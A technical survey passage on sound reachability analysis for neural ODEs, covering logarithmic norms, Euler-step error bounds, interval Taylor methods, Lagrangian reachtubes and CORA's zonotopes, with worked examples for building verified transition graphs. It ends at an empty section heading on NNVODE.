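For a differentiable vector field on a convex region, the largest logarithmic norm of the Jacobian over that region serves as μ. *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory* traces the concept to Germund Dahlquist's 1958 thesis, which introduced it to bound errors in solving differential equations. The logarithmic norm of a matrix A is the limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0, where I is the identity matrix. It measures how fast a small step from x to x + hAx can stretch a vector x. *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line* (2017) lists the formulas for common norms. For the Euclidean norm, it is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. For the max norm, which is the size of a vector's largest coordinate, it is the largest row sum of A after every off-diagonal entry is replaced by its absolute value. The matrix in Reissig and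 colleagues' growth bound treats signs the same way.

In *Contractivity of neural ODEs*, Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) study this constant for one-layer networks, dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), where σ is the activation function. The Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. Finding the worst D over all possible slopes is a nontrivial optimization problem. They also warn that the solutions need not converge even if every eigenvalue of DA has a negative real part at every moment.

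The one-neuron model has this form, with A = −1 and b = 0. The slope of tanh approaches 0 far from the origin, so the best μ over the whole line is 0. As with the growth bound, computing μ separately for each cell gives a better value, here −0.28.

Control theorists have already combined Euler steps with such constants to build finite coverings of a state space. In *Control Synthesis of Nonlinear Sampled Switched Systems using Euler's Method*, Le Coënt, De Vuyst and colleagues (2017) cover a region with balls and move each centre by an Euler step. They then use μ, L and the largest speed to compute the radius of a new ball that contains the exact solutions from the whole original ball. For the cell [1, 1.25], a ball of radius 0.125, a single step of length 1 gives a radius of 0.90. Ten steps of length 0.1 give 0.14, and the enclosure, about [0.33, 0.62], meets only the correct cells. Le Coënt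 and colleagues recommend shorter steps, especially when μ is negative.

The method is sound only if the constants are true upper bounds. Le Coënt and colleagues compute them with a numerical optimizer, Octave's `sqp` function, which can stop at a local maximum. A trained network may have many local maxima, so bounding the Jacobian by interval arithmetic would be safer for a neural ODE. Neumaier's *Global, rigorous and realistic bounds for the solution of dissipative differential equations* combines interval analysis with logarithmic norms to obtain rigorous enclosures, which remain valid for all time if the system is uniformly dissipative.

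### Residual networks as Euler steps

A residual network that computes x + f(x) performs one Euler step of length 1 for the neural ODE dx/dt = f(x). If the residual network itself is the model of interest, its Euler graph is already sound.

Not every residual network is an Euler scheme. Avelin and Nyström (2019), in *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights*, note that the original ResNet design applies an activation after adding the correction to x. Removing this outer activation gives the Euler form. All layers must also share weights for the vector field to be independent of time.

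When the weights differ between layers, adding layers may not bring the network closer to a differential equation. Sander and colleagues give an example with N layers, in which layer n has the weight (−1)ⁿ and adds the square of its weight, divided by N, to its input. Starting from 0, the network outputs 1 for any N, while a neural ODE whose weight moves linearly from each layer's value to the next outputs 1/3. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) shows that if the weights vary smoothly with depth, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A dynamics model with a fixed vector field avoids this difficulty because taking N Euler steps applies the same residual block N times.

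### Transferring a verdict between the two models

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, turn the error of one Euler step into a verification method. They compare the neural ODE at time 1 with the residual network u + f(u), for all inputs u in a given set. To verify the neural ODE, they:

1. enclose its reachable tube from time 0 to time 1;
2. enclose all values of ½f′(x)f(x) for x in the tube, which gives the error set;
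3. enclose the outputs of the residual network;
4. add every possible error to every possible output, and check whether the result lies inside the safe set.

If an enclosure of the residual network's outputs, enlarged by the error set, lies within the safe region, the neural ODE is safe. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown". The reverse direction starts from an enclosure of the neural ODE's final states and adds the error set with its sign reversed. In both directions, the enlarged enclosure must lie within the safe region, because knowing that one model is safe does not prove that the other is. Similarly, an unsafe output of the residual network proves the neural ODE unsafe only if that output stays unsafe whichever error in the set is added.

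Their derivation contains a step that needs repair when the state has several coordinates. The error is given as ½f′f at one unknown time t*, but Taylor's theorem in this form allows a different time for each coordinate. For example, take rotation around the origin, f(x, y) = (−y, x), starting from (1, 0). The product f′f has length 1 at all times, so the formula would require an error of length exactly 0.5, but the actual error is (−0.4597, −0.1585), which has length 0.486. It is shorter because, by the integral formula, the error is a weighted average of ½f′f over the whole step, and an average of points on a circle lies inside the circle. Enclosing the values of ½f′f in a box solves the problem, because a box also contains all averages of its points. Sayed and colleagues do this in their experiment.

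Both directions also require the reachable tube of the neural ODE, so a user can't avoid continuous-time analysis altogether. A tool that computes a tight tube up to time 1 has already enclosed the final states, so going through the residual network then adds little to verifying the neural ODE. It helps more when the tube is loose and quick to compute. In the one-neuron example, the tube [0.2384, 1.25] only loosely bounds where solutions end, but combined with the Euler step it gave both correct edges and no others.

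### The experiment and the factor of 16 million

The test model is a five-dimensional neural ODE that approximates a system converging to a fixed point. Its vector field is a tanh layer multiplied by a 5 × 5 weight matrix, plus a tiny linear term. The safety property requires the first two coordinates to lie in the box [0.2, 0.6] × [0.3, 0.85] at time 1. Sayed and colleagues use CORA to compute the tube in 20 pieces, enclose the error for each piece, and put a box around the result.

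The method proves the property in both directions. Some simulated end states of the neural ODE lie outside the enclosure of the residual network's outputs, so the margin was necessary. The error box extends at most 0.064 from 0 in any coordinate. With the bound of Sander and colleagues, the margin is 0.64 on each side, which widens every enclosure by 1.28. The safe box is only 0.4 by 0.55, so neither proof can succeed with that margin.

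The claimed improvement of about 16 million is a ratio of volumes in five dimensions, from this single example. The fifth root of 16 million is about 28, so the new box is on average 28 times narrower per coordinate. The same narrowing in two dimensions would give a ratio of less than 800. *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sayed, 2026) repeats the 16 million figure without mentioning volume.

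Much of the difference also comes from how the earlier bound is applied. The Lipschitz constant is 3.62, so the factor (e^3.62 − 1)/3.62 is about 10, which raises the bound from 0.064 to 0.64. But this factor describes errors that grow over many steps. For a single step, e₀ is 0, and the recursion that Sander and colleagues prove gives h²M/2 alone, which is 0.064 here. Without the unnecessary factor, their bound is a cube extending 0.064 in every direction, and the volume ratio falls to about 160. The remaining advantage, a factor of about 2.8 per coordinate, comes from keeping separate upper and lower limits for each coordinate.

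### From a network verifier to transitions

In their later paper on TNODEV, Sayed and colleagues present the error bound as a way to reuse existing verifiers for ordinary neural networks. The bound can also be used to compute the edges of a graph, although this use is assembled here from published parts. For a sampling period τ, the residual network is x + τf(x), and the error box encloses τ²/2 · f′(x)f(x) over the cell's tube. For each cell, the builder encloses the network's outputs, adds the error box, and draws an edge to every cell that the result intersects. The tube from the first step can also be used for the check between sampling times.

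Some verifiers only check whether an output can lie in a given box. With these, the builder can account for the Euler error by enlarging each target cell. If the error in a coordinate lies between p and q, a target from a to b becomes the interval from a − q to b − p. The builder may leave out an edge only if the verifier proves that no output from the starting cell lies in the enlarged target. If the verifier times out, the builder must keep the edge.

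The margin becomes a problem when it is wide compared with the cells. In the one-neuron example, the error ranges from 0.1105 to 0.1925, a width of 0.082, which is harmless for cells of width 0.25. If the builder divides the cell into ten but keeps the same rough tube, the error range for the first piece, [1, 1.025], is still 0.082 wide, more than three times the width of the new cells. Even a single starting state has a margin, because the second derivative varies along its solution. Refining the grid therefore helps only if the builder also shortens the steps.

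Taking several Euler steps per period stacks several copies of the residual block, which gives the verifier a deeper network to analyse. The proven error margin may shrink only modestly if the accumulated bound relies on a large Lipschitz constant. With L = 3.62 and a one-step margin of 0.064 in the max norm, ten steps reduce the proven margin only to about 0.037, although the actual Euler error should fall roughly tenfold. Replacing L with the logarithmic norm in the same max norm does not tighten the bound, because the row of the weight matrix that determines the logarithmic norm has a diagonal entry of 0, so its value is also 3.62. Another norm might give a smaller value.

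Strong contraction can also make the margin too wide. In the earlier example with f(x) = −10x and a step of 0.25, the flow takes the state 1 to 0.08, while the Euler step gives −1.5. The solution's second derivative is 100x, so the error lies between 0.25 and 3.13, and the corrected enclosure runs from −1.25 to 1.63. The enclosure is sound but wider than the distance the solution travels. A negative μ limits how earlier errors spread but doesn't reduce the new error from each step, so the only remedies here are a shorter step or a more accurate method.

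## Interval Taylor methods: CAPD, Flow* and Lagrangian reachtubes

Bounding the error of an Euler step requires a set that contains every solution for the whole step. In the one-neuron model, that set came from an argument specific to its vector field, whose solutions slow down as they fall. Validated integration finds such a set automatically and then uses it to bound the remainder of a Taylor series of any order. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) dates the approach to Moore's work in the 1960s. Validated integration aims to compute a guaranteed bound on the flow that includes all discretization and rounding errors.

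The basic tool is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval and each operation with one that returns an interval containing every possible result. Evaluating the formula for a vector field f in this way on a box B gives a box f(B) that contains f(x) for every x in B.

### A rough box for the whole step

Moore's method takes each step in two stages. The first looks for a box B that contains all solutions from the starting set X until time h. A candidate B qualifies if

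X + [0, h] · f(B) ⊆ B.

This follows from Picard iteration, a standard way of constructing solutions. It begins with the constant curve at a starting state x₀ and repeatedly replaces a curve u(t) with x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(u(s)) ds. If u stays in B, the values f(u(s)) stay in f(B), so the new curve stays in X + [0, h] · f(B) and therefore in B. Every curve in the sequence stays in B, and so does their limit, which is the solution.

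Under the model dx/dt = −tanh x, states that start in the cell [1, 1.25] never move faster than tanh 1.25, or 0.8483. Over a step of length 1, no state can fall by more than 0.8483, so the box [0.1517, 1.25] passes the test. The box is rough, since the true reachable tube is [0.4199, 1.25], but computing it doesn't require knowing the flow.

To find a candidate, Neher and colleagues start from X and apply the left side of the test repeatedly until the box stops growing, but in exact arithmetic it may never stop. For example, with f(x) = x, X = [1, 2] and h = 0.1, the successive upper endpoints are 2.2, 2.22, 2.222 and so on. Widening the candidate slightly, to [1, 2.3], makes it pass the test.

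The test also limits the step size h. For f(x) = −10x and the starting state 1, no box passes if h is greater than 0.1, even though the solution shrinks towards 0. Neher and colleagues point out that this is the same limit as for Euler's method, however many Taylor terms the second stage uses.

### The Taylor step and its remainder

The second stage expands the solution in time and evaluates the last term over the rough box:

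x(h) ∈ x₀ + h f(x₀) + … + hⁿ/n! · f⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(x₀) + hⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)! · f⁽ⁿ⁾(B).

Here f⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th time derivative of the velocity along a solution, so f⁽¹⁾ is the product f′f from the Euler error. Taylor's theorem evaluates the last derivative at unknown times, and evaluating it over all of B covers them, as the error box did for the Euler step.

For the cell [1, 1.25], a second-order series gives x₀ − u + ½(u − u³), where u = tanh x₀. Its values range from 0.3983 to 0.5207 across the cell. The remainder over the rough box lies between −0.0333 and 0.0461, so the enclosure is [0.365, 0.567], which intersects only the two correct cells. The enclosure's width is 0.20, compared with 0.28 for a first-order series over the same rough box and 0.14 for the true image.

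This calculation used the exact range of the series, which interval arithmetic does not provide. Computing x₀ − tanh x₀ with intervals gives [1, 1.25] − [0.7616, 0.8483] = [0.1517, 0.4884], about twice as wide as the true range, because interval subtraction treats the two occurrences of x₀ as unrelated (the dependency problem). With exact ranges for each separate term, the second-order enclosure grows to [0.237, 0.695], which adds a spurious edge to [0, 0.25]. Enclosures computed this way can only get wider with each step, even when all solutions move closer together.

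The mean value form avoids most of the loss by evaluating the series P only at the centre c of the cell X and enclosing the other values by P(c) + P′(X)(X − c). In the example, P(c) is 0.4553 and the slope stays below 0.558, so the enclosure including the remainder is [0.352, 0.571], which again gives only the correct edges.

Replacing h with t in the same series gives an enclosure at each time t between 0 and h. For the cell [1, 1.25], this shrinks the enclosure of the tube from [0.152, 1.25] to [0.365, 1.25]. If the set [0.2, 0.3] were unsafe, the rough box would raise a false alarm, but the refined tube would not. Some solvers return the series itself, so a user can evaluate it later at any time it covers. INTLAB's *DEMOTAYLORMODEL Short demonstration of the Taylor model toolbox* describes such output, where each piece encloses the solution at every time in its interval.

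### How outward rounding covers floating-point error

Outward rounding moves each computed lower end down to the next number the computer can store and each upper end up, so the stored interval contains the exact one. The Picard test also needs outward rounding, because an inclusion that holds only due to rounding error is not a valid proof.

In the INTLAB demonstration, the solver integrates y′ = y/2 over two time units from the initial value y = 1. The exact answer is e, and after five steps the computed interval contains it with a width of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. That width comes from truncation and rounding errors.

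If an enclosure contains a polynomial, the method must also account for rounding in the coefficients. Neher and colleagues give an example in four-digit decimal arithmetic, where the sum of x and 0.3333x is 1.3333x but is stored as 1.333x. For x between −1 and 1, the rounding error is at most 0.0003 in absolute value, so the method adds [−0.0003, 0.0003] to the error interval.

For a neural ODE, the proof then covers the exact solution of the equation with the weights given to the verifier. If someone exports the trained weights with only a few decimal places, the verifier analyses a slightly different model. The hyperbolic tangent also needs a routine with a proven error bound, because an ordinary maths library only approximates it.

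### The wrapping effect

The vector field f(x, y) = (y, −x), which a single linear layer can represent, rotates every state about the origin. After an eighth of a turn, an axis-aligned square stands on one corner. The smallest axis-aligned box around it has sides √2 times as long and twice the area. The next step must then propagate every state in this box, including those that no solution from the square reaches.

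After eight such steps, the true set is the original square again, but the sides of the computed box are 16 times as long. Shorter steps make this worse. The factor is about 366 with 100 steps per turn, and it approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps get shorter. All this growth comes from boxing, because the calculation has no truncation or rounding error.

Goubault and Putot, in *RINO*, observed a milder form of this in their tool for analysing systems with neural controllers. Reducing the time step did not necessarily give tighter results, because smaller steps improved the Taylor approximation but lost precision by enclosing the set more often.

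### Lohner's coordinates and Taylor models

CAPD, a C++ library for computer-assisted proofs about dynamical systems, uses a method by Rudolf Lohner that lets the box turn with the flow. It stores a set as c + Qr, where c is a centre, Q is a matrix of coordinate directions and r ranges over a box. At each step it:

1. moves the centre by a validated Taylor step;
2. encloses the derivative of the flow with respect to the starting state, which describes how small displacements from the centre turn and stretch;
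3. chooses new directions Q that follow this derivative;
4. encloses the remaining differences and errors in a box along the new directions.

In the rotation example, Q turns with the square and r grows only through rounding and remainder terms. The derivative in step 2 is the solution V of the variational equation dV/dt = f′(x)V, starting from the identity matrix. For a model with 12 state variables, this adds 144 unknowns.

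A rotated box still has flat sides, while a nonlinear flow bends sets. Flow*, a reachability tool for systems that can also switch between different equations, uses Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval. For the cell [1, 1.25], one can write the starting state as 1.125 + 0.125s, with s between −1 and 1. After one time unit, the state lies in

0.4553 + 0.0611s + [−0.0333, 0.0504].

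The polynomial describes how the end state depends on the starting state, and the interval bounds everything else, including the neglected curvature. The next step uses the same variable s, so the method keeps this dependence from step to step. In INTLAB's example, subtracting a Taylor model with the range [−3, 5] from itself gives exactly 0, while interval subtraction gives [−8, 8].

Taylor model methods can also combine Moore's two stages by applying the Picard test to a polynomial with a candidate error interval instead of a box. When multiplication produces terms above the chosen degree, the method adds their range to the error interval. With several state variables, the polynomials can describe curved, non-convex sets. An INTLAB example maps a small square four times through a cubic function. The Taylor models closely follow the bent outline of the resulting set, while boxes and convex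 polygons cover a much larger area.

This takes memory and time. A full polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables has 1,820 coefficients, and the tool needs one such polynomial for each neuron it evaluates.

### The stretching-factor balls of LRT and LRT-NG

The Lagrangian ReachTube algorithm (LRT) tracks a single solution and a ball around it. *Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2017) bounds how far apart two solutions can move by bounding the derivative of the flow with respect to the initial state. If this derivative stretches no vector by more than a factor of Λ anywhere in a starting ball of radius δ, every solution that starts in the ball ends within Λδ of the centre's end state.

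For the one-neuron model, the derivative of the exact flow over one time unit stays below 0.599 on the cell [1, 1.25], so the half-width shrinks from 0.125 to 0.075. The growth bound that used the worst slope throughout the period gave 0.094. LRT does not have the exact derivative, so it puts a box around the current ball and uses CAPD to enclose the variational equation's solutions from that box.

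The stretching factor depends on how one measures length. LRT uses ‖x‖_M = √(xᵀMx), where M is a positive definite matrix, and the balls are ellipsoids in ordinary coordinates. Cyranka and colleagues' later paper on the continuous-time version has a two-dimensional example with the derivative matrix

F = [1, 1; −4, 1].

F can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 4.19 in the Euclidean norm, but only up to 2.24 in a norm adapted to F's eigenvectors. If five steps all had this derivative, the proven radius would grow by a factor of about 1,300 in the first norm and 56 in the second.

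LRT-NG, the successor presented by Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues in *Lagrangian Reachtubes* (2020), aims to minimize the volume of the ellipsoid instead of the stretching factor. Minimizing the stretching factor need not minimize the volume, and they call the earlier formula a correct result for the wrong optimization problem. Their new metric gives the ellipsoid the shape that the linearized flow gives to the initial ball. They prove that this minimizes the volume when the derivative at the centre is known exactly. In practice, the computation encloses all derivatives in an interval matrix, so the final radius still needs a safety margin.

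LRT-NG also computes a Euclidean ball that encloses the reachable set. Because of interval uncertainty, the ellipsoid can extend beyond the ball in some directions even if the ellipsoid has a smaller volume. Both contain the reachable set, so their intersection does too, and using this smaller set gives tighter bounds on the derivatives in the next step.

The last change is that LRT-NG restarts each step from the midpoint of the interval around the exact centre and adds the possible error to the radius. LRT carried the whole interval from step to step, which led to wrapping. If σ is the old centre error, Λ the stretching factor near the centre and ε the new integration error, the updated error is Λσ + ε. This is the same recursion as for accumulated Euler errors, but every term is a proven bound.

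### How CLRT fills the gaps between time points

The balls of LRT and LRT-NG hold only at the ends of steps. Cyranka and colleagues suggest using CAPD's rough boxes for the times in between, which gives a sound but coarse tube. CLRT, their continuous-time version, instead enlarges the ball at the start of each step from radius δ to a radius Δ that satisfies

δ + h · max‖f(x)‖_M ≤ Δ,

with the maximum taken over the enlarged ball. A solution moving at this speed for time h covers at most the distance Δ − δ, so it cannot leave. The condition is a Picard test with a ball in place of a box.

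Since a numerical optimizer can miss the true maximum, Cyranka and colleagues use one only for a first guess. They then use dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers, to check whether the enlarged ball contains a state that violates the condition. If dReal proves that none exists, Δ is valid. Otherwise, the algorithm increases Δ and repeats the check. Before searching for Δ, it halves the time step until the flow's displacement varies little across the ball.

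A symmetric ball can include states that no solution reaches. For the cell [1, 1.25] and a step of 0.1, Δ = 0.213 satisfies the condition and gives a ball from 0.912 to 1.338, although no solution rises above 1.25. The box version of the test accounts for the direction of motion and gives [0.915, 1.25].

### A neural network as the vector field

High-order Taylor methods need many derivatives of f along a solution, and writing them out for a network would produce enormous formulas. Automatic differentiation computes the coefficients one after another without such formulas. Take a network with one hidden layer, and let

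z = W₁x + b, y = tanh z, dx/dt = W₂y.

The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so y′ = (1 − y²)z′ for each neuron. Let a subscript k denote the coefficient of tᵏ, and write q for 1 − y². Comparing powers of t gives

(k+1) yₖ₊₁ = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (j+1) zⱼ₊₁ qₖ₋ⱼ and (k+1) xₖ₊₁ = W₂yₖ.

The starting state x₀ determines z₀ and y₀, which give x₁. This determines z₁ and y₁, which give x₂, and so on. Each new order takes another pass through the network. For the one-neuron model, the first two passes give x₁ = −tanh x₀ and x₂ = ½(tanh x₀ − tanh³ x₀), as in the second-order series. A sigmoid layer works the same way with the derivative σ(1 − σ), and a deeper network repeats the rule for each layer.

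RINO uses automatic differentiation with tanh and sigmoid networks, but these networks are controllers that read the state at intervals and hold their output constant in between. Its benchmarks therefore do not show how well the method works when a network supplies the whole vector field.

Interval evaluation gets looser as the network gets wider. Suppose two neurons both compute tanh x and the output layer subtracts one from the other. The true output is 0, but for x in [1, 1.25] interval arithmetic gives [−0.087, 0.087]. Summing eight such pairs gives [−0.70, 0.70]. Neurons in real networks are rarely identical, but their outputs are related because they share inputs, and interval arithmetic ignores that relation.

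Depth adds a wrapping effect inside the network. For example, applying the linear layer (x, y) ↦ ((x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2) twice returns the original state, but interval arithmetic makes the box √2 times wider each time. Ten such layers make the box 32 times wider, even though together they leave every state unchanged. These overestimates shorten the step that the Picard test permits, and several of them multiply together in the higher derivatives.

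Taylor models keep more of these relations, but a network requires composing them layer by layer, and the resulting enclosure can be wrong if a model is used outside the range where it is valid. Neher and colleagues demonstrate this with e^(cos x). Their model of the exponential function is valid between −0.69 and 0.69, but cos x can be 1. Substituting the model of cos x into it gives an enclosure at x = 0 of [2.339, 2.662], which excludes the true value, 2.718. The remainder for a tanh layer must therefore hold for every input the layer can receive from the current set, and the tool has to recompute the remainder if the set grows.

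With a ReLU network, the Taylor expansion beyond first order fails when a solution crosses a kink. RINO accepts only differentiable activations, and LRT-NG assumes that f is at least twice differentiable. The Picard test needs only a continuous f and an interval evaluation of it. The test also gives an end-of-step bound, x(h) ∈ x₀ + h f(B), because the average velocity along a solution lies in f(B). This bound is sound for ReLU networks but loose. For the tanh cell with h = 1, it gives [0.15, 1.10].

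A more accurate approach is to enclose the ReLU network in a polynomial plus an interval and treat the interval as a disturbance that may vary over time. Goubault and Putot describe POLAR, a controller verifier that builds such polynomials for layers with differentiable or non-differentiable activations. Using them for a whole neural vector field is this report's own combination of published methods.

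### Results on neural models and on Dubins car

Gruenbacher and colleagues compared LRT-NG with Flow* and CAPD on two neural models. In both, a continuous-time recurrent network with eight neurons balances a pole on a cart. Each neuron has its own differential equation, so the neurons and the four physical variables together give 12 dimensions. The researchers call the first network a neural ODE. The second is a liquid time-constant network (LTC), in which a neuron's inputs also affect how fast it responds. The Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that steers while moving at constant speed, contains no network.

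| System | Dimension | Initial radius | Time horizon | LRT-NG | Flow* | CAPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 3 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.118 |
| Cart-pole with neural ODE | 12 | 0.0001 | 1 | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | failed | failed |
| Cart-pole with LTC | 12 | 0.0001 | 0.35 | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | failed | failed |

The last three columns give the average volume of the enclosures, using each tool's best result with Taylor or Runge–Kutta methods of order at most 4. Volumes in 12 dimensions look tiny because each is a product of 12 small widths. A 12-dimensional cube with a volume of 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ has sides of about 0.006, roughly 30 times the initial width of 0.0002.

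On the first cart-pole system, neither Flow* nor CAPD got past time 0.135. On the LTC system, LRT-NG reached 0.57, while Flow* failed before 0.29 and CAPD before 0.33. LRT-NG needed time steps of 10⁻⁵ on the cart-pole system and 10⁻⁶ on the LTC system, so one time unit of the cart-pole system took 100,000 steps.

LRT-NG's developers ran all the tools, and the settings strongly affect the results. On Dubins car, raising the order of Flow* from 2 to 4 reduced its average volume from 6.6 to 0.045. The written discussion describes Flow* as blowing up and CAPD as the best tool on this benchmark, which contradicts the fourth-order result. INTLAB's demonstration uses order 18 for a two-dimensional system, so Taylor models are not limited to order 4. Goubault and Putot also found that two competing verifiers did poorly with RINO's fixed time step, so they used settings published for those verifiers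 instead. One of LRT-NG's developers, Jacek Cyranka, is also an author of CAPD, but none of the developers is an author of Flow*.

*GoTube*, a later paper by Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, some of them the same researchers, tests longer horizons. It reports that LRT-NG, Flow* and CAPD all blow up at about 20 seconds on Dubins car. On both cart-pole systems, the paper's own statistical method reaches a 10-second horizon, but LRT-NG fails. The paper also tests a 16-dimensional recurrent network that learned its dynamics from data, and so is closer to a neural ODE dynamics model than a controlled cart-pole is. None of the other tools could handle this network, even over 2 seconds.

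CLRT does better on Dubins car over a shorter horizon. With an initial diameter of 0.02 and a horizon of 10, Cyranka and colleagues report an average volume of 10⁻⁴ for CLRT and 10⁻³ for CAPD. But on a seven-dimensional biological model, CAPD's volume is about 10,000 times smaller than CLRT's.

For a finite graph, the size of the starting set matters more than the length of the horizon, because every edge starts from a whole cell. Covering a 12-dimensional unit cube with cells of half-width 0.0001 would take more than 10⁴⁴ of them. On a two-dimensional heart-cell model, LRT-NG gave the tightest enclosure from a radius of 0.0001. From a radius of 0.001, LRT-NG's enclosure blew up first, followed by CAPD's, while Flow*'s stayed tight to the end. On a four-dimensional robot arm, increasing the radius from 0.005 to 0.05 raised LRT-NG's average volume by a factor of about 10 million, even though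 the horizon was slightly shorter, whereas scaling the set by 10 in every direction accounts for a factor of only 10,000.

These results favour Taylor models over stretching-factor balls for grids in low dimensions, where cells are wide and the polynomials are still manageable.

### Intersecting the enclosures with grid cells

The simplest way to draw edges is to put an axis-aligned box around the final enclosure and use that box in the overlap test. This is sound, but it discards the shape that the method preserved.

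Cyranka and colleagues give the metric M = [7, −9.5; −9.5, 19] from one of their LRT experiments. Its unit ball is a tilted ellipse with an area of 0.48, and the smallest upright box around it has an area of 1.08. If the ellipse is centred on a cell in a grid with cells 0.2 wide, it meets 23 cells and the box meets 35, so replacing the ellipse with the box adds 12 spurious transitions.

In 12 dimensions, the smallest box around even an untilted ball has about 3,000 times the ball's volume. A ball method also adds volume at the start of the period, because it has to cover the cell with a ball, and the smallest Euclidean ball around a 12-dimensional cube has almost 1,000 times the cube's volume.

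A builder can avoid the final boxing with a separate test for each candidate cell. These tests are standard, but their use for the edges of a neural ODE's graph is assembled here. The upright box still helps by ruling out distant cells quickly. For the others, the test depends on the type of enclosure:

- For a transformed box c + Qr, express the candidate cell in the coordinates r and check whether its range misses the box of allowed values. If this simple check is inconclusive, a linear program can decide whether the two sets intersect.
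- For an ellipsoid, find a lower bound on the distance from the centre to the cell in the metric M. If it exceeds the radius, the sets are disjoint.
- For a Taylor model, divide the range of the starting variables s into pieces and enclose the image of each piece, including the error interval. If every image misses the cell, no edge is necessary.

The tilted square from the discussion of wrapping illustrates the first test. Suppose its corners are at (0, 0), (1, −1), (2, 0) and (1, 1). The cell [1.6, 1.8] × [0.6, 0.8] lies inside the upright box around the square. Measured along the side from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the square runs from 0 to 1.41, but every state in the cell has a coordinate of at least 1.55, so the abstraction gets no edge to that cell.

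Taylor models can exclude cells that every convex enclosure must include. Let the end states be (s, s²) for s between −1 and 1, with a negligible error interval. Any convex set containing this curve also contains the cell [−0.2, 0.2] × [0.6, 0.8]. Dividing the range of s into four equal pieces excludes this cell, because the two middle pieces have second coordinates of at most 0.25 and the two outer pieces have first coordinates at least 0.5 from 0. This requires no further integration, whereas dividing the starting cell would require running the solver once for each piece.

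As with a network verifier, the builder keeps the edge when a test is inconclusive. The tests also need outward rounding, because validated integration does not prevent rounding errors in the later comparisons. To check the times between samples, the builder applies the same tests to the pieces of the flowpipe, with time as an additional variable in each Taylor model.

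## NNVODE and CORA: zonotopes and star sets

CORA, the MATLAB toolbox that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used to build their aircraft graph, reduces wrapping by using zonotopes, which a linear map can turn and stretch without loss of precision. Few neural vector fields are linear, so CORA replaces the field with a linear one for each short step and bounds the difference. NNVODE, a verifier for neural ODEs by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, passes nonlinear differential equations to CORA and handles the other parts of a model with star sets.

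### Zonotopes and star sets

Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, in CORA's *Manual v2026*, define a zonotope as the set of all states

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are the generators. One of their examples has centre (1, 1) and generators (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). This zonotope is a hexagon with corners at (−2, 1), (0, −1), (2, −1), (4, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 3). Its area is 16, while that of the smallest axis-aligned box around it is 24.

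Multiplying a zonotope's centre and each of its generators by a matrix gives the zonotope's exact image, so the square in the earlier rotation example stays the same size after any number of steps. Adding an error box appends a generator for each coordinate, so the list of generators grows with every step. CORA shortens the list by enclosing the zonotope in one with fewer generators, which brings back some wrapping.

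Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so no zonotope is a triangle. A star set also consists of states c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, but any finite list of linear inequalities may restrict the coefficients. For example, the star set with c = (0, 0), v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and the inequalities α₁ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear map changes c and the vectors vᵢ but not the inequalities.

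The inequalities are useful for ReLU layers. If a neuron's input x can be positive or negative, the exact method splits the star set in two. One part gets the inequality x ≥ 0 and keeps its values, while the other gets x ≤ 0 and the output 0. Each such neuron can double the number of sets. The approximate method keeps a single set and adds a new coefficient y for the neuron's output. If x ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the inequalities

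y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

hold for the true output but also allow other values. For x between −1 and 1, they allow every pair (x, y) in the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

### A CORA step for a nonlinear vector field

Near a chosen state x*, a smooth vector field equals

f(x) = f(x*) + A(x − x*) + e(x),

where A is the Jacobian at x* and e(x) is the linearization error. CORA treats e as an unknown disturbance that may vary within a fixed error set E during the step. The difficulty is that bounding e requires knowing where the solutions go, which depends on e. As in the Picard test, the way out is to guess and then check:

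1. Choose x* near the middle of the region that the solutions will cross, and compute A.
2. Guess an error set E.
3. Enclose the reachable tube of the linear system with disturbances from E.
4. Bound e over this tube. If the bound lies within E, accept the step. Otherwise, enlarge E, shorten the step or split the starting set.

For the one-neuron model dx/dt = −tanh x, the cell [1, 1.25] and a single step of length 1, a suitable x* is 0.72, which gives the linear field −0.617 − 0.619(x − 0.72). The linear flow shrinks the cell's width by a factor of e^(−0.619), from 0.25 to 0.135, and with the guess E = [0, 0.11] the disturbance adds 0.082. The resulting enclosure, [0.411, 0.627], contains the true image [0.4199, 0.5596] and meets only the two cells that the true image meets.

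The guess also passes the check. The tube is [0.411, 1.25], so no state in it is more than 0.53 from x*. The second derivative of −tanh x lies between 0 and 0.77 there, so e is between 0 and ½ · 0.77 · 0.53², or 0.108. Since the bound depends on the square of the distance, shorter steps reduce it quickly. With a step of 0.1 and x* in the middle of the new tube, it falls to about 0.01.

With several state variables, CORA multiplies the zonotope by the matrix exponential e^(Ah) and adds a set that covers the constant term and the disturbance. To cover the times within the step, it encloses the start and end sets together and adds a margin because solutions curve between them. The manual by Althoff and colleagues describes enclosures for single points in time and for time intervals, so CORA can supply both the edges and the check between samples.

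CORA also offers polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the coefficients βᵢ and can therefore represent some of the curvature that an ordinary zonotope has to cover with a wider error set.

### Layers and ODE blocks in NNVODE

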